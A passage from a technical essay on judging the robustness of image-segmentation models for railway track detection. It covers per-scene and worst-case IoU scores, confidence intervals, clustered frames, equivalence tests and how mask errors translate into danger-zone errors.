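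Railway vegetation provides a real case of a high average with a failing class. Bätz and colleagues trained three networks on RailSem19 and tested them on their own images, with separate classes for low plants, such as grass, and high ones, such as trees. They scored whole images and then only the area between the two rails of a track. Their mIoU is the mean over low vegetation, high vegetation and background:

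| Model trained on RailSem19 | mIoU, whole images | Low vegetation, whole images | mIoU, between the rails | Low vegetation, between the rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | 70.5% | 39.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Mask2Former | 71.6% | 42.6% | 46.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 71.5% | 41.4% | 44.1% | 0.1% |

DeepLabV3+ detected almost no low vegetation between the rails, yet its mIoU there, averaged over three classes, is 44.1%. It scored 32.9% on high vegetation, so it must have scored about 99.3% on background. Background is easy to score well on because it covers nearly all the pixels in that area, and it contributes three quarters of the average.

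The whole-image and between-the-rails scores aren't directly comparable, because the former cover 110 test images and the latter only the 65 with matching track annotations. The labelling rules differ too. RailSem19 tends to label plants on the track as part of the track, so the models had learned to do the same, which counted as an error in the new test. The low scores may therefore reflect the training labels more than the networks' ability to recognise grass.

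When Bätz and colleagues trained the networks on labels that include plants on the track, IoU for low vegetation between the rails rose by 30 to 40 points, to between 33% and 40%. Whole-image mIoU rose by only 4 to 6 points. Someone choosing training data by the whole-image score would have missed most of the benefit in the area that matters most for safety.

### Several objects in one scene

A per-scene score also pools the pixels of every object of the class in the image. If a model finds a nearby track of 9,000 pixels perfectly but misses a distant siding of 1,000, the scene scores 0.90, although the average of the two tracks' scores is 0.50.

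Medical researchers face this problem with patients who have several tumours. Jaus, Seibold and colleagues give an artificial example in *Every Component Counts*, in which a model outlines the two larger of three spheres and misses the smallest. The Dice score is 98% when computed over all three together, but 66% when computed for each sphere and averaged. Their method, CC-Metrics, assigns every point in the scan to the nearest true tumour, computes the score separately in each resulting region and averages the scores. A false detection therefore lowers the score of the nearest tumour.

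On AutoPET, a set of body scans with an average of ten tumours per patient, a widely used network called nnU-Net had an ordinary Dice score of 67.5% but a per-tumour score of only 47.4%. UNETR scored higher than DynUNet on ordinary Dice (41.6% to 33.5%) but lower per tumour (28.0% to 30.5%). On HECKTOR, where patients average only about two tumours, the two scores were almost identical for every network tested.

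CC-Metrics would need changes before it could score rails. Jaus and colleagues designed it for images in which neighbouring pixels are always the same real distance apart, which isn't true of a view from a train cab. CC-Metrics also treats connected pixels as one object, so two tracks that meet at a switch would count as one. An evaluator could instead use annotations that identify each track and report the share of each track's length that the model found.

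Scoring objects separately doesn't always change the average much. Wang and colleagues tried a similar score that divides an image's false-positive pixels among its objects in proportion to their size. DeepLabV3+ scored 69.8% on Cityscapes by this measure and 70.2% when scored per scene. The difference is small partly because classes such as road and sky have no separate objects and kept their per-scene scores.

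### The lowest-scoring scenes

Even a per-scene average for a single class can hide the four drops in the 200-scene example. One remedy is to average only the lowest scores. The worst-q% mean sorts the scenes from lowest score to highest and averages the first q per cent. With n scenes and sorted scores s_1 ≤ s_2 ≤ … ≤ s_n:

Worst-q% mean = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m) / m

Here m is n × q/100, rounded down but never below 1. With 200 scenes, the worst-5% mean covers ten scenes and the worst-1% mean covers two.

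Suppose that before the rain, the ten lowest scores were 0.41, 0.43 and so on up to 0.59, with an average of 0.50. In the rain, the scores of four other scenes fall from 0.85 to 0.35, which puts them among the lowest ten. The worst-5% mean drops by 8 points to 0.42, while the ordinary average drops by only one point.

The worst-5% mean can still miss a large drop. If the four scenes had fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, none would have entered the lowest ten, and the mean would have stayed at 0.50. It compares the worst scenes before with the worst scenes after, and these may be different scenes. To find the largest drops, an evaluator has to sort the scenes by how much each score changed.

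Wang and colleagues computed worst-5% and worst-1% means separately for each class and then averaged over the classes. These are four of their 15 models on Cityscapes, with the backbone in brackets:

| Model | Pooled mIoU | Per-scene mIoU | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (MobileNetV2) | 75.4% | 66.8% | 15.4% | 5.0% |
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-101) | 80.9% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 5.0% |
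| SegFormer (MiT-B4) | 80.8% | 70.7% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| UPerNet (ConvNeXt) | 81.8% | 71.2% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

A model with a pooled mIoU above 80% can have a worst-5% mean below 20%. UPerNet has the highest averages and SegFormer the highest worst-case scores, though the differences between the two models are small.

Averaging over classes before picking the worst images makes their scores look much better. When Wang and colleagues ranked whole images by their mean over classes, the worst 5% averaged 59.2% for DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, compared with 17.1% when they picked the worst images for each class separately. A missed pole barely lowers an image's mean if the model labels the road, sky and buildings correctly.

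On another dataset, PASCAL Context, per-scene mIoU ranged from 46% to 60%, but every model had a worst-1% mean of 0%. For an average over 60 classes to be 0, each class must have had images with practically no overlap. A typical class appears in roughly 490 of the 5,104 test images, so its worst 1% is about four images. A model scores 0 for a class on an image if it misses the class completely, even if the class covers only a few pixels. The result shows that complete misses occur in every class, but not that they are common or serious. It also doesn't help in choosing between the models, because they all tie at 0.

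Wang and colleagues also offer a summary that doesn't depend on one value of q. They average ten means: the worst-10% mean, the worst-20% mean and so on up to 100%. A scene in the lowest tenth counts about 29 times as much as one in the highest, because it enters all ten means instead of only the last, and each scene has more weight in a mean taken over fewer scenes. Wang and colleagues recommend this summary where the worst outcomes matter most.

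Wang and Dai used the worst-q% mean in their 2025 paper to check whether their labelling method, which replaces the argmax rule, also helps on difficult images. These are the per-scene scores with the argmax rule and with their method:

| Dataset | Average, argmax → new method | Worst 5%, argmax → new method |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 87.8% → 88.3% | 44.8% → 46.2% |
| Cityscapes | 75.7% → 76.2% | 59.0% → 60.0% |
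| ADE20K | 56.9% → 57.7% | 25.0% → 25.6% |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 38.5% → 40.1% | 2.1% → 2.7% |

Worst-case performance improved on every dataset, as Wang and Dai say. The worst images gained more than the average on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, but less on ADE20K and LiTS. Even with their method, predictions for the worst 5% of LiTS images have almost no overlap with the reference.

### What to publish

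No single number replaces the per-scene results. An evaluator who tests a model before and after an alteration can publish all of the following at little extra cost, because the scores already exist:

1. **Every paired change**, in a file with one row per scene. Each row gives the IoU before and after, the number of reference pixels and the conditions in which the scene was filmed. Readers can then compute any average they prefer.
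2. **A sorted plot** of the changes. In the 200-scene example it would be a flat line at zero with four points far below it. Wang and Dai use a related plot, which sorts images by their score under the old method and draws both methods' scores for each one.
3. **Quantiles** of the changes, such as the median and the 5th and 1st percentiles.
4. **The number of scenes below a failure floor**, a limit that the evaluator fixes before testing.
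5. **Results by condition**, such as night, tunnels or heavy rain, with the number of scenes in each group.
6. **The worst scenes themselves**, with the image, the reference mask and the predicted mask.

Here are some of these figures for the 200-scene example, where four scenes fall from 0.85 to 0.35 and the failure floor is an IoU of 0.50:

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean change | −0.01 |
| Median change | 0 |
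| 5th percentile of the changes | 0 |
| 1st percentile of the changes | −0.50 |
| Average of the ten largest drops | −0.20 |
| Scenes below the floor | 5 before, 9 after |

The 5th percentile doesn't show the problem because only 2% of the scenes got worse. A percentile is the value at one position in the sorted list, so it doesn't depend on how bad the scenes below that position are. The average of the ten largest drops does depend on this, although it combines the four failures with six unchanged scenes.

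A failure floor is convincing only if the evaluator sets it in advance. Someone who has seen the results could put the floor at 0.34, just under the scores of the four scenes, and report no failures among them. For thin objects, the floor should also be in units that fit the use. A limit such as "at least 90% of the rail's length found, with an offset of no more than 10 cm" is easier to connect to what the train needs than an IoU of 0.50. If the rail is two pixels wide, a prediction shifted by one pixel already falls below 0.50.

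Breaking results down by condition can show that a small average loss hides a large loss in one condition. If ten of the 200 scenes show the track at night and all four drops are among them, the mean change at night is −0.20 and four of the ten night scenes have failed. The overall average loss was small mainly because the test set contained so few night scenes. The average loss would be much larger on a railway that runs half its trains at night. But ten scenes give only a rough estimate of the loss at night, and an evaluator who tries enough groupings will find one that looks bad by chance.

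The worst scenes are more useful with a description of what went wrong. Bernhard, Amoroso and colleagues, in *What’s Outside the Intersection?*, sort every wrong pixel into one of three types:

- **Boundary errors** lie close to an edge that the model found but drew inaccurately.
- **Extent errors** lie further away, where the model found part of an object but made it much too large or too small.
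- **Segment errors** belong to an object that the model missed or invented entirely.

Dividing each count by the union gives three shares that, together with the IoU, add up to 100%, so each share shows how much that type of error lowered the score. The shares distinguish three rail errors that all give an IoU of 0.60. If a four-pixel-wide rail is predicted one pixel to the side, the remaining 40% is all boundary error. If 200 of the rail's 500 rows are missing, nearly all of it is extent error. If the model adds a false rail in the grass, all of it is segment error.

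The split between boundary errors and segment errors depends on how close to an edge an error must be to count as a boundary error. Bernhard and colleagues use 0.25% of the image diagonal for Cityscapes, which would be 5 or 6 pixels on a RailSem19 image, and their method can extend the boundary zone to twice that distance. If a predicted rail lies beside a narrow real one without overlapping it, the method would count a segment error even if the gap is only a few centimetres on the ground.

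### Noisy scores and bad labels

Critics can object that the worst scenes are a poor basis for judging a model. A worst-1% mean may rest on one or two images, so it could change a lot with a different test set, and the lowest scores may come from mistakes in the reference masks.

The study by Wang and colleagues supports both points. They warn that a worst-1% mean could vary widely on small datasets such as DeepGlobe Land, where the worst 1% of the 160 test images is a single image, and suggest averaging over the worst 5% or more instead. Retraining the same network also changes the worst-image scores more than it changes the overall average. For DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-34 backbone on Cityscapes, the standard deviation over three trainings was 0.07 points for the average over all images, 0.55 for the worst 5% and 2.30 for the worst 1%. They also found two COCO-Stuff images with wrong labels,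 on which most models scored 0.

Different models often score lowest on the same scenes. On Cityscapes, the worst of the 500 test images was one of the same two for all 15 models. On DeepGlobe Land, 13 models shared a single worst image, and on COCO-Stuff, 11 did. Agreement was much weaker on ADE20K and PASCAL Context, where no image was the worst for more than three models. When many models fail on the same image, it may be hard or its label may be wrong. The score doesn't show which, so someone has to look at the image, and that is a good reason to publish the worst scenes.

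Comparing each scene's score before and after an alteration reduces the effect of errors in the reference masks. A scene with a badly wrong mask usually scores low both times, so it appears among the lowest scores but not among the largest drops.

Chance can still affect which scenes drop furthest. A streak of simulated rain might cover a distant rail that another random pattern would leave visible. The evaluator can repeat the alteration with several patterns to see whether the same four scenes fail each time. If they do, something about those scenes makes the model vulnerable. If different scenes fail each time, the model has a general weakness that affects about 2% of images, which is no less serious.

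If a second annotation suggests that a label is wrong, the evaluator can publish the scores against both masks. Deleting the scene is harder to justify, because it removes a low score without showing that the model was right. Checking only the low-scoring scenes would also bias the results, because it would correct label errors that lower the model's score and leave those that raise it, such as a mask that omits a siding the model also missed. The second annotator should therefore redraw a random sample of the other scenes too.

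## What confidence intervals can and cannot show

In the 200-scene example, simulated rain lowers the average IoU for rails by 0.01. Another 200 scenes from the same railway would probably give a slightly different figure, because they would include more or fewer scenes in which the model collapses. A confidence interval is a range around the result that allows for this variation. A 95% interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Here the true value is the average change over all the scenes the evaluator could have drawn. The rate a method actually achieves, called its coverage, can fall well below 95% when a few scenes collapse and many others are unchanged.

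### The mean change

The usual method for a mean is the t formula:

1. Subtract each scene's IoU before the rain from its IoU after it. Four of the 200 changes are −0.50 and the other 196 are 0.
2. Average the changes, which gives −0.01.
3. Compute their standard deviation, a measure of how far single changes lie from the mean. Here it is √(0.98/199), or 0.0702.
4. Divide it by the square root of the number of scenes. The result, 0.0702/√200 = 0.00496, is the standard error, which measures how much the mean itself would vary from test to test.
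5. Multiply the standard error by a factor from Student's t distribution, which is 1.972 for 200 scenes and 95% confidence, and go that far to either side of the mean.

−0.01 ± 1.972 × 0.00496 = −0.0198 to −0.0002

The subtraction in the first step narrows the interval. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises paired comparisons wherever the design allows them. If the IoU varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.15, treating the dry and rainy images as two unrelated sets would give an interval of about ±0.03, three times as wide, because differences between easy and hard scenes would add to the uncertainty about the effect of the rain.

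The percentile bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling:

1. Draw 200 changes at random from the list of 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scenes come up several times and others not at all.
2. Average the drawn changes.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The ends of what remains are the ends of the interval.

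In this example, the average of a resample depends only on how many collapsed scenes it contains, since each one lowers the average by 0.0025. About 1.8% of resamples contain none and about 2.0% contain more than eight. Both groups fall within the tails that the interval leaves out, so it runs from −0.020 (eight collapsed scenes) to −0.0025 (one). El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, lean towards the bootstrap because it assumes no particular distribution of scores. The bootstrap took less than a second on their laptop.

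Both intervals end just below zero, so there is some evidence that rain lowers the average. With three collapses instead of four, the t interval would end at +0.001 and the bootstrap interval at 0.

Neither interval limits how much IoU a single scene can lose. Each of the 200 changes is either 0 or −0.50, and both values lie outside the t interval. Suppose instead that rain lowered the IoU by 0.08 in half of the scenes and raised it by 0.06 in the other half. The mean, standard deviation and t interval would be the same, but no scene would lose more than 0.08. Testing more scenes would narrow the t interval without limiting the loss in any one scene. With 20,000 scenes and the same rate of collapse, the interval would run from −0.011 to −0.009, yet 400 scenes would each lose 0.50.

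### The share of scenes that fail

The collapses need an interval of their own. Rain pushed 4 of the 200 scenes below the failure floor, or 2%. Three common methods turn such a count into an interval:

| Failed scenes | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% to 70% | 17% to 69% | 12% to 74% |

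The Wald interval is the textbook formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of n cases. It is unreliable when failures are rare, and after a test without failures it puts the failure rate at exactly zero, with no margin of error. Wilson's formula and the Clopper–Pearson method avoid this. In a large study of interval methods for medical images (André, Heitz and colleagues, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026), Wilson's interval came close to 95% coverage for classification accuracy even with ten images. The Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary, but for railway failures an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

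In the last row, all four failures occur among the ten night scenes. The failure rate at night could be anywhere from about one scene in six to two in three, so the evaluator knows there is a problem but not how large it is.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 scenes is (1 − p)^200, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1.5%. An evaluator who sees none can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of scenes gives nearly the same limit. (The table gives 1.8% to 1.9% because a two-sided interval allots half of its 5% error to the lower end.) Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 scenes without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes 2,995.

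### A bound from the worst scene

Similar arithmetic works without a failure floor. By definition, 95% of scenes score above the 5th percentile. The chance that 59 independent scenes all do so is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. In the other 95.2% of tests, at least one scene scores at or below the 5th percentile, so the lowest of the 59 scores is a lower bound on the 5th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of scores.

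The statistician Samuel Wilks published this method in 1941, and engineers use it where each measurement is expensive. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 59 samples for the 95% level and 299 for the 99% level, both with 95% confidence. The paper uses upper limits because the danger is high contamination, whereas for IoU the concern is low scores.

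With a larger test set, the evaluator can use a less extreme score as the bound. The second-lowest score is enough with 93 scenes, and the fifth-lowest with 200. In the example, the four lowest scores after the rain are all 0.35 and the fifth-lowest is 0.41, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such scenes score 0.41 or more. The tenth-lowest score, which marks the lowest 5% of this test set, is 0.51. The bound is lower because it allows for the possibility that the test scenes were unusually easy.

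Wilks' method also has to set its limit at one of the observed scores. With 200 scenes, the fifth-lowest score gives 97.4% confidence and the sixth-lowest only 93.8%, with no option in between. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) identifies a major limitation of the method, which is that its limits are often more extreme than necessary.

Results can be worse than such a bound, though readers can easily mistake it for the worst case. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 59 runs, noted the highest value, and then repeated this 1,000 times. In 234 of the repeats, the highest value exceeded the original one. On average, half of the repeats would exceed it, because two tests of equal size are equally likely to contain the most extreme value. If the worst of 59 rail scenes scores 0.55, the bound allows one scene in 20 to score lower,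 and it doesn't limit how much lower.

### How often the intervals are right

Nobody can check coverage on a real test set, because the true value is unknown. André and colleagues worked around this with per-case scores from 19 models on 12 tasks in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition to segment organs and tumours. For each of the 228 pairs of model and task, they fitted a smooth curve to the scores and treated it as the true distribution, so they knew the true mean. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, from 10 to 250 cases, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that mean.

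With only ten cases, intervals for the mean Dice score of a typical pair had 92.5% coverage using the t formula and 88% to 89% using bootstrap methods. From about 50 cases, the choice of method made little difference. A typical pair needed about 50 cases for an interval 0.1 wide and about 250 for one 0.05 wide. A quarter of the pairs needed fewer than 50 cases even for the narrower interval, so the spread of scores matters as much as the number of cases.

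Confidence intervals for average surface distance, measured in millimetres, needed about 75 cases to reach 92.5% coverage, compared with 25 for Dice. Unlike a Dice score, which can't fall below 0, a distance has no limit on how bad it can get, so its distribution can be more lopsided. André and colleagues found that the more lopsided a distribution was, the more cases its intervals needed. Intervals for rail offsets in centimetres will probably need more cases too.

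Confidence intervals for mean scores failed most badly on distributions with outliers, because a sample can miss the outliers. Suppose that 2% of scenes score 0.50 lower in the rain and the others don't change. A test of 50 scenes has a 36% chance of including none of the affected scenes. The mean change is then 0 and the interval has no width, so it misses the true value of −0.01. The t interval contains the true value in nearly all other tests, so its coverage is about 64% instead of 95%. With 200 scenes, coverage rises to 91%. Fifty cases were enough for a typical medical Dice score, but they are far too few here.

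André and colleagues report that switching to the median restores good coverage in such cases if the evaluator uses the percentile bootstrap. But in the rail example, the median change is 0 with or without the four collapses, so even a reliable interval for it would not reflect the scenes that matter most.

The choice of bootstrap also matters. SciPy, a widely used Python library, defaults to a variant called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which shifts the cut-off points to allow for bias and skew. BCa worked very well for means, but its coverage for medians got worse as the test sets grew. To measure skew, BCa recalculates the statistic with one case left out at a time. A median can then take at most three different values, which is too few to measure skew. In the 200-scene example, the median would always be 0, and the correction would divide zero by zero. André and colleagues found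 the percentile bootstrap the most dependable across settings.

Some methods guarantee their coverage at any sample size, but their intervals can be wide. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, uses only the lowest and highest possible values. A paired change can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so 200 scenes give an interval of ±0.19 around the mean, which is too wide to be useful here.

### How precise published scores are

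*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined how precise the published averages were in all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. More than half gave no measure of variability and only one reported confidence intervals, although 83% claimed to beat the state of the art.

To estimate how wide the missing intervals would have been, they calculated each standard deviation from the mean Dice score, using a relationship fitted to Decathlon results and checked on 56 earlier competitions. They could do this for 77 papers. The median interval around the best method's score was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap of 0.01 between first and second place. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's mean score lay inside the winner's interval.

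One method may still be better in those comparisons. Both methods usually run on the same images, so a paired interval for their difference could be much narrower than the interval for either score. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that whether to trust a reported mean is a separate question from which method is better.

Small test sets are a large part of the problem. In *How Precise Are Performance Estimates for Typical Medical Image Segmentation Tasks?*, El Jurdi and Colliot (2022) trained a standard network to outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, and tested it on 110 scans. The Dice score averaged 80.7 points with a standard deviation of 10.75. They then drew 100 smaller test sets of each size from the same scans:

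| Scans in the test set | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 points |
| 20 | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 4.2 points |

The interval widths varied a lot between small sets, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points at 20 scans. A test set that happens to contain no difficult scans looks more precise than it is. In the 2022 journal experiments that El Jurdi and Colliot surveyed, the median separate test set had 21 cases.

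Their follow-up with Varoquaux used a stronger network and added brain tumours. The t-style formula and the bootstrap gave very similar intervals on both tasks. With a standard deviation of about 3 points, 100 to 200 scans were needed to get an interval one point wide, while harder tasks needed more than 1,000.

All of this evidence comes from medical images, so applying it to rails is an inference. The relationship between an interval's width, the spread of scores and the number of scenes is arithmetic and should carry over, but the number of scenes required probably won't. Most of these figures are also for Dice rather than IoU. Around a Dice score of 0.90, the same differences between scenes are about 1.65 times as large in IoU, so an interval of the same width needs 2.7 times as many scenes. Paired changes also have a different distribution from ordinary scores, often with many values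 near zero and a few large drops. The calculation with 50 scenes shows how unreliable an interval can be in that situation.

### Frames from the same journey

We have so far treated every scene as an independent observation, which is wrong for frames from one train journey because they share the track, weather, light and dirt on the lens. If the model fails in one frame, it will probably fail in the next, so the second failure adds little information. Counting such frames as independent is usually called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research, where someone simulates a million data packets in a single run and claims a million observations.

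Suppose the 200 scenes come from ten journeys with 20 frames each. The remedy is to average the changes within each journey and apply the t formula to the ten averages:

| Where the four collapses occur | Interval from 200 frames | Interval from 10 journeys |
|---|---|---|
| All in one journey | −0.020 to −0.0002 | −0.033 to +0.013 |
| In four different journeys | −0.020 to −0.0002 | −0.019 to −0.001 |

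Grouping the frames by journey changes the interval little when the collapses are spread out, but when they all come from one journey, the interval more than doubles in width and includes zero. The share of failures also becomes less certain, because the test then has one bad journey out of ten, and Wilson's interval for that runs from 2% to 40%. The rule about the worst of 59 scenes likewise requires independent scenes, so 59 frames from one journey would not satisfy it.

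A cluster bootstrap handles the same problem by resampling whole journeys. The evaluator repeatedly draws ten journeys with replacement, keeps every frame of each journey drawn, with its scores before and after the rain, and averages the changes. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients this way because images of the same patient share anatomy and disease. With all four collapses in one journey, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of −0.030 to 0. This is narrower than the t interval from the same ten journeys, and probably too narrow, because the bootstrap methods fell short with ten cases in the study by André and colleagues.

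The effect of grouping related images on a confidence interval varies. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) studies medical models that receive a caption with each image. On 681 colonoscopy images, a retrained model scored 1.2 Dice points below the published one. Treating every image as independent gave an interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points for the deficit. Resampling 273 groups of related frames instead gave a wider interval, from a deficit of 2.6 points to an advantage of 0.3. On 2,113 chest X-rays from 474 people, resampling people instead of images moved the main model's intervals by at most 1.1 points.

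Some of the colonoscopy sets did not label their video sequences. The paper started a new group wherever the file numbers jumped or neighbouring images stopped resembling each other, and repeated the analysis with stricter and looser limits. Evaluators could treat train footage the same way if the sequence labels are missing. RailSem19 averages 16 frames in each of its 530 video sequences, so the problem could easily arise there.

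The right group to resample may also be larger than a journey. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tests video-prediction models in 27,000 trials, resampled whole videos and found little further dependence when it checked coarser groups. Train journeys on the same line share bridges, masts and ballast, so generalising to other lines requires test scenes from several lines. The number of lines then limits how precise the estimate can be.

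### Test scenes, retraining and annotation

Each interval so far covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test scenes. That is enough for a claim about one trained model, such as the exact version installed on a train. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs, because the same recipe produces a different model each time. In the colonoscopy and ultrasound study, three models trained with the same recipe scored 74.2, 67.8 and 59.7 Dice points on the same 65 breast scans when given an uninformative caption.

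*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, by Knopov and Shvai (2026), separates the noise from the test items from the noise from training. A larger test set reduces only the first, and reducing the second takes more training runs. Suppose IoU has a standard deviation of 0.15 between scenes, and average IoU has a standard deviation of 0.01 between training runs. After one training run and a test on 200 scenes, the two sources contribute about equally to a combined standard error of 0.015. With 10,000 scenes, the combined standard error is still 0.010.

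A confidence interval that ignores variation between training runs can make an uncertain result look precise. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* estimated that models trained on only the word for lesion size in each caption kept 90% of the benefit of full captions. Resampling only the images gave an interval of 80% to 100%, but also resampling the three training runs of each model widened it to 51% to 133%.

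Adding scenes doesn't always reduce the effect of annotation errors. Random errors make scores vary more from scene to scene, which widens the interval, but they also lower the average. In the earlier example of misplaced annotations, a perfect model averaged only 0.73. With 10,000 scenes, its interval would run from 0.730 to 0.737, which is narrow but far below the score of 1 it would get with correct annotations.

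El Jurdi and colleagues suggest computing a second interval for the agreement between human annotators on the same test set and comparing it with the model's. If the two overlap, the model may already be as close to the reference as another annotator would be. They also warn that an interval describes only cases like those in the test set. Even a narrow interval from summer daytime scenes doesn't show how well the model will do in snow at night.

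### When a test finds no significant drop

Researchers often call a drop significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. An interval can include zero because the change is small or because the test was imprecise, so a non-significant drop doesn't show that the alteration did no harm. In the earlier case, 20 of the 200 scenes lose 0.40 and 60 gain 0.10, but the drop in the mean isn't significant because the interval for the mean change runs from −0.029 to +0.009.

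An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest average change that would be unimportant in use. The test then assumes that the true change is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a drop as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. Knopov and Shvai show that passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely inside the margin.

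Here are three versions of the example with a margin of 0.02:

| Test | 95% interval | Significant drop? | 90% interval | Within ±0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 independent scenes lose 0.50 | −0.020 to −0.0002 | Yes | −0.018 to −0.002 | Yes |
| 20 lose 0.40 and 60 gain 0.10 | −0.029 to +0.009 | No | −0.026 to +0.006 | No |
| 10 journeys, with all 4 collapses in one | −0.033 to +0.013 | No | −0.028 to +0.008 | No |

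The first test finds a significant drop and equivalence at the same time. There is no contradiction, because the average drop is probably real and also smaller than the margin. The other two tests settle nothing. They find neither a significant drop nor equivalence, and an evaluator who reported only the missing significance would make the weakest tests look the most favourable. (A gain would not count against a robustness claim, so the evaluator could drop the upper limit and check only that the interval stays above −0.02. The three verdicts would be the same.)

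A small test may have almost no chance of showing that two methods are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an earlier experiment in which two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a detection metric. Each method was trained twice, and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed to show that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai calculated that the test had about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the methods were identical, raising that chance to 80% would have required training each method 12 times.

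An evaluator can do the same calculation for scenes before testing. If the paired changes have a standard deviation of 0.07 and the true average change is zero, the evaluator needs roughly 105 independent scenes for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 0.02. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples that number to roughly 420. Like a failure floor, the margin is convincing only if the evaluator sets it before seeing the results.

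The first test in the table passes even though scores collapsed on four scenes, because its margin applies to the average. The share of failures needs its own limit. With 4 failures in 200 scenes, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate above 4.5% with 95% confidence. That would satisfy a limit of 5% but not 3%. Meeting the 3% limit at the same failure rate would take about 900 independent scenes.

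## What a claim of robustness has to establish

The average change in the 200-scene example passes an equivalence test, even though the rail mask collapses in four scenes. A developer could quote that average as evidence that a train using the model is safe. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. IoU tracks the hazard, so a small drop in IoU means a small increase in danger.
2. The test scenes represent the conditions in which the train will run.
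3. Rain barely changes the IoU.
4. The estimate of that change is precise.
5. Therefore the model is robust enough to be safe.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four premises were true. A model that never marks a rail has an IoU of 0 in both sunshine and rain, so its score doesn't change. The argument also needs the premise that the model was good enough before the rain. In the example, five scenes were already below the failure floor of 0.50.

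### From a mask to a danger zone

How dangerous a wrong mask is depends on how the rest of the system uses it. RailSafeNet, the tram warning system by Valach and Gruber, uses the mask to draw three danger zones, which end 60, 100 and 200 cm from the rails. To convert these distances into pixels, the software measures the width of the track in the mask at several heights in the image and assumes each width equals the standard gauge of 1,435 mm. A second network detects people, vehicles and other objects. The software counts an object as an intrusion if any of 12 points around the edge of its bounding box lies inside a zone.

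Suppose each rail is four pixels wide and the mask places both rails one pixel, or 18 mm, to the side. The IoU is 0.60 whether the rails shift in the same direction or towards each other. If they shift in the same direction, the measured gauge is still correct and the outer zone moves by only 18 mm. If both shift inwards, the measured gauge is 36 mm too small, and the software draws 2 m about 50 mm too short. It also starts from a rail that is already 18 mm out of place, so the zone ends 68 mm too close to the track on each side.

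The same calculation can give a failure floor. If the tram operator can accept an outer zone that is 10 cm too narrow, each rail may be at most 26 mm too far inwards. Where the track is less than about 60 pixels wide, 26 mm is less than one pixel. At that distance the operator would have to accept a looser limit or draw wider zones.

Valach and Gruber tested the zones on a parked tram at a depot in Pilsen. They marked the three distances with tape, took photographs from the driver's position and compared the tape with the computed zones. In a photograph of curved track, the mask was too narrow on one side, which moved the zone inwards by about 3 to 4 cm. They consider such deviations minimal, which seems reasonable for a zone 2 m wide. But the tram was stationary, and they had masked out the other tracks by hand. The test also doesn't show how the zone error relates to their IoU of 65%, which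 is an average over 11 classes.

The four collapsed scenes could therefore be harmless or dangerous. On a rail four pixels wide, an IoU of 0.35 may mean that the mask is shifted sideways by 1.9 pixels, or about 35 mm, which is roughly the deviation that Valach and Gruber accept. The same score may also mean that the mask misses 65% of the rail's length, so the software can't draw a zone along most of the track.

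### A small drop that hides the distance

A loss of 0.01 in every scene could be worse than four collapses. On straight, flat track, the track's width in the image and its height below the horizon are both inversely proportional to distance, so the share of track pixels beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the bottom of the image shows the track 5 m ahead, the part beyond 50 m contains (5/50)², or 1%, of the track's pixels. A model that marks the first 50 m perfectly and nothing beyond has an IoU of 0.99.

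A train travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 96 m to stop. If rain caused the mask to lose all the track beyond 50 m, the IoU would fall by only 0.01, but the software would have no track to check in nearly half of the stopping distance.

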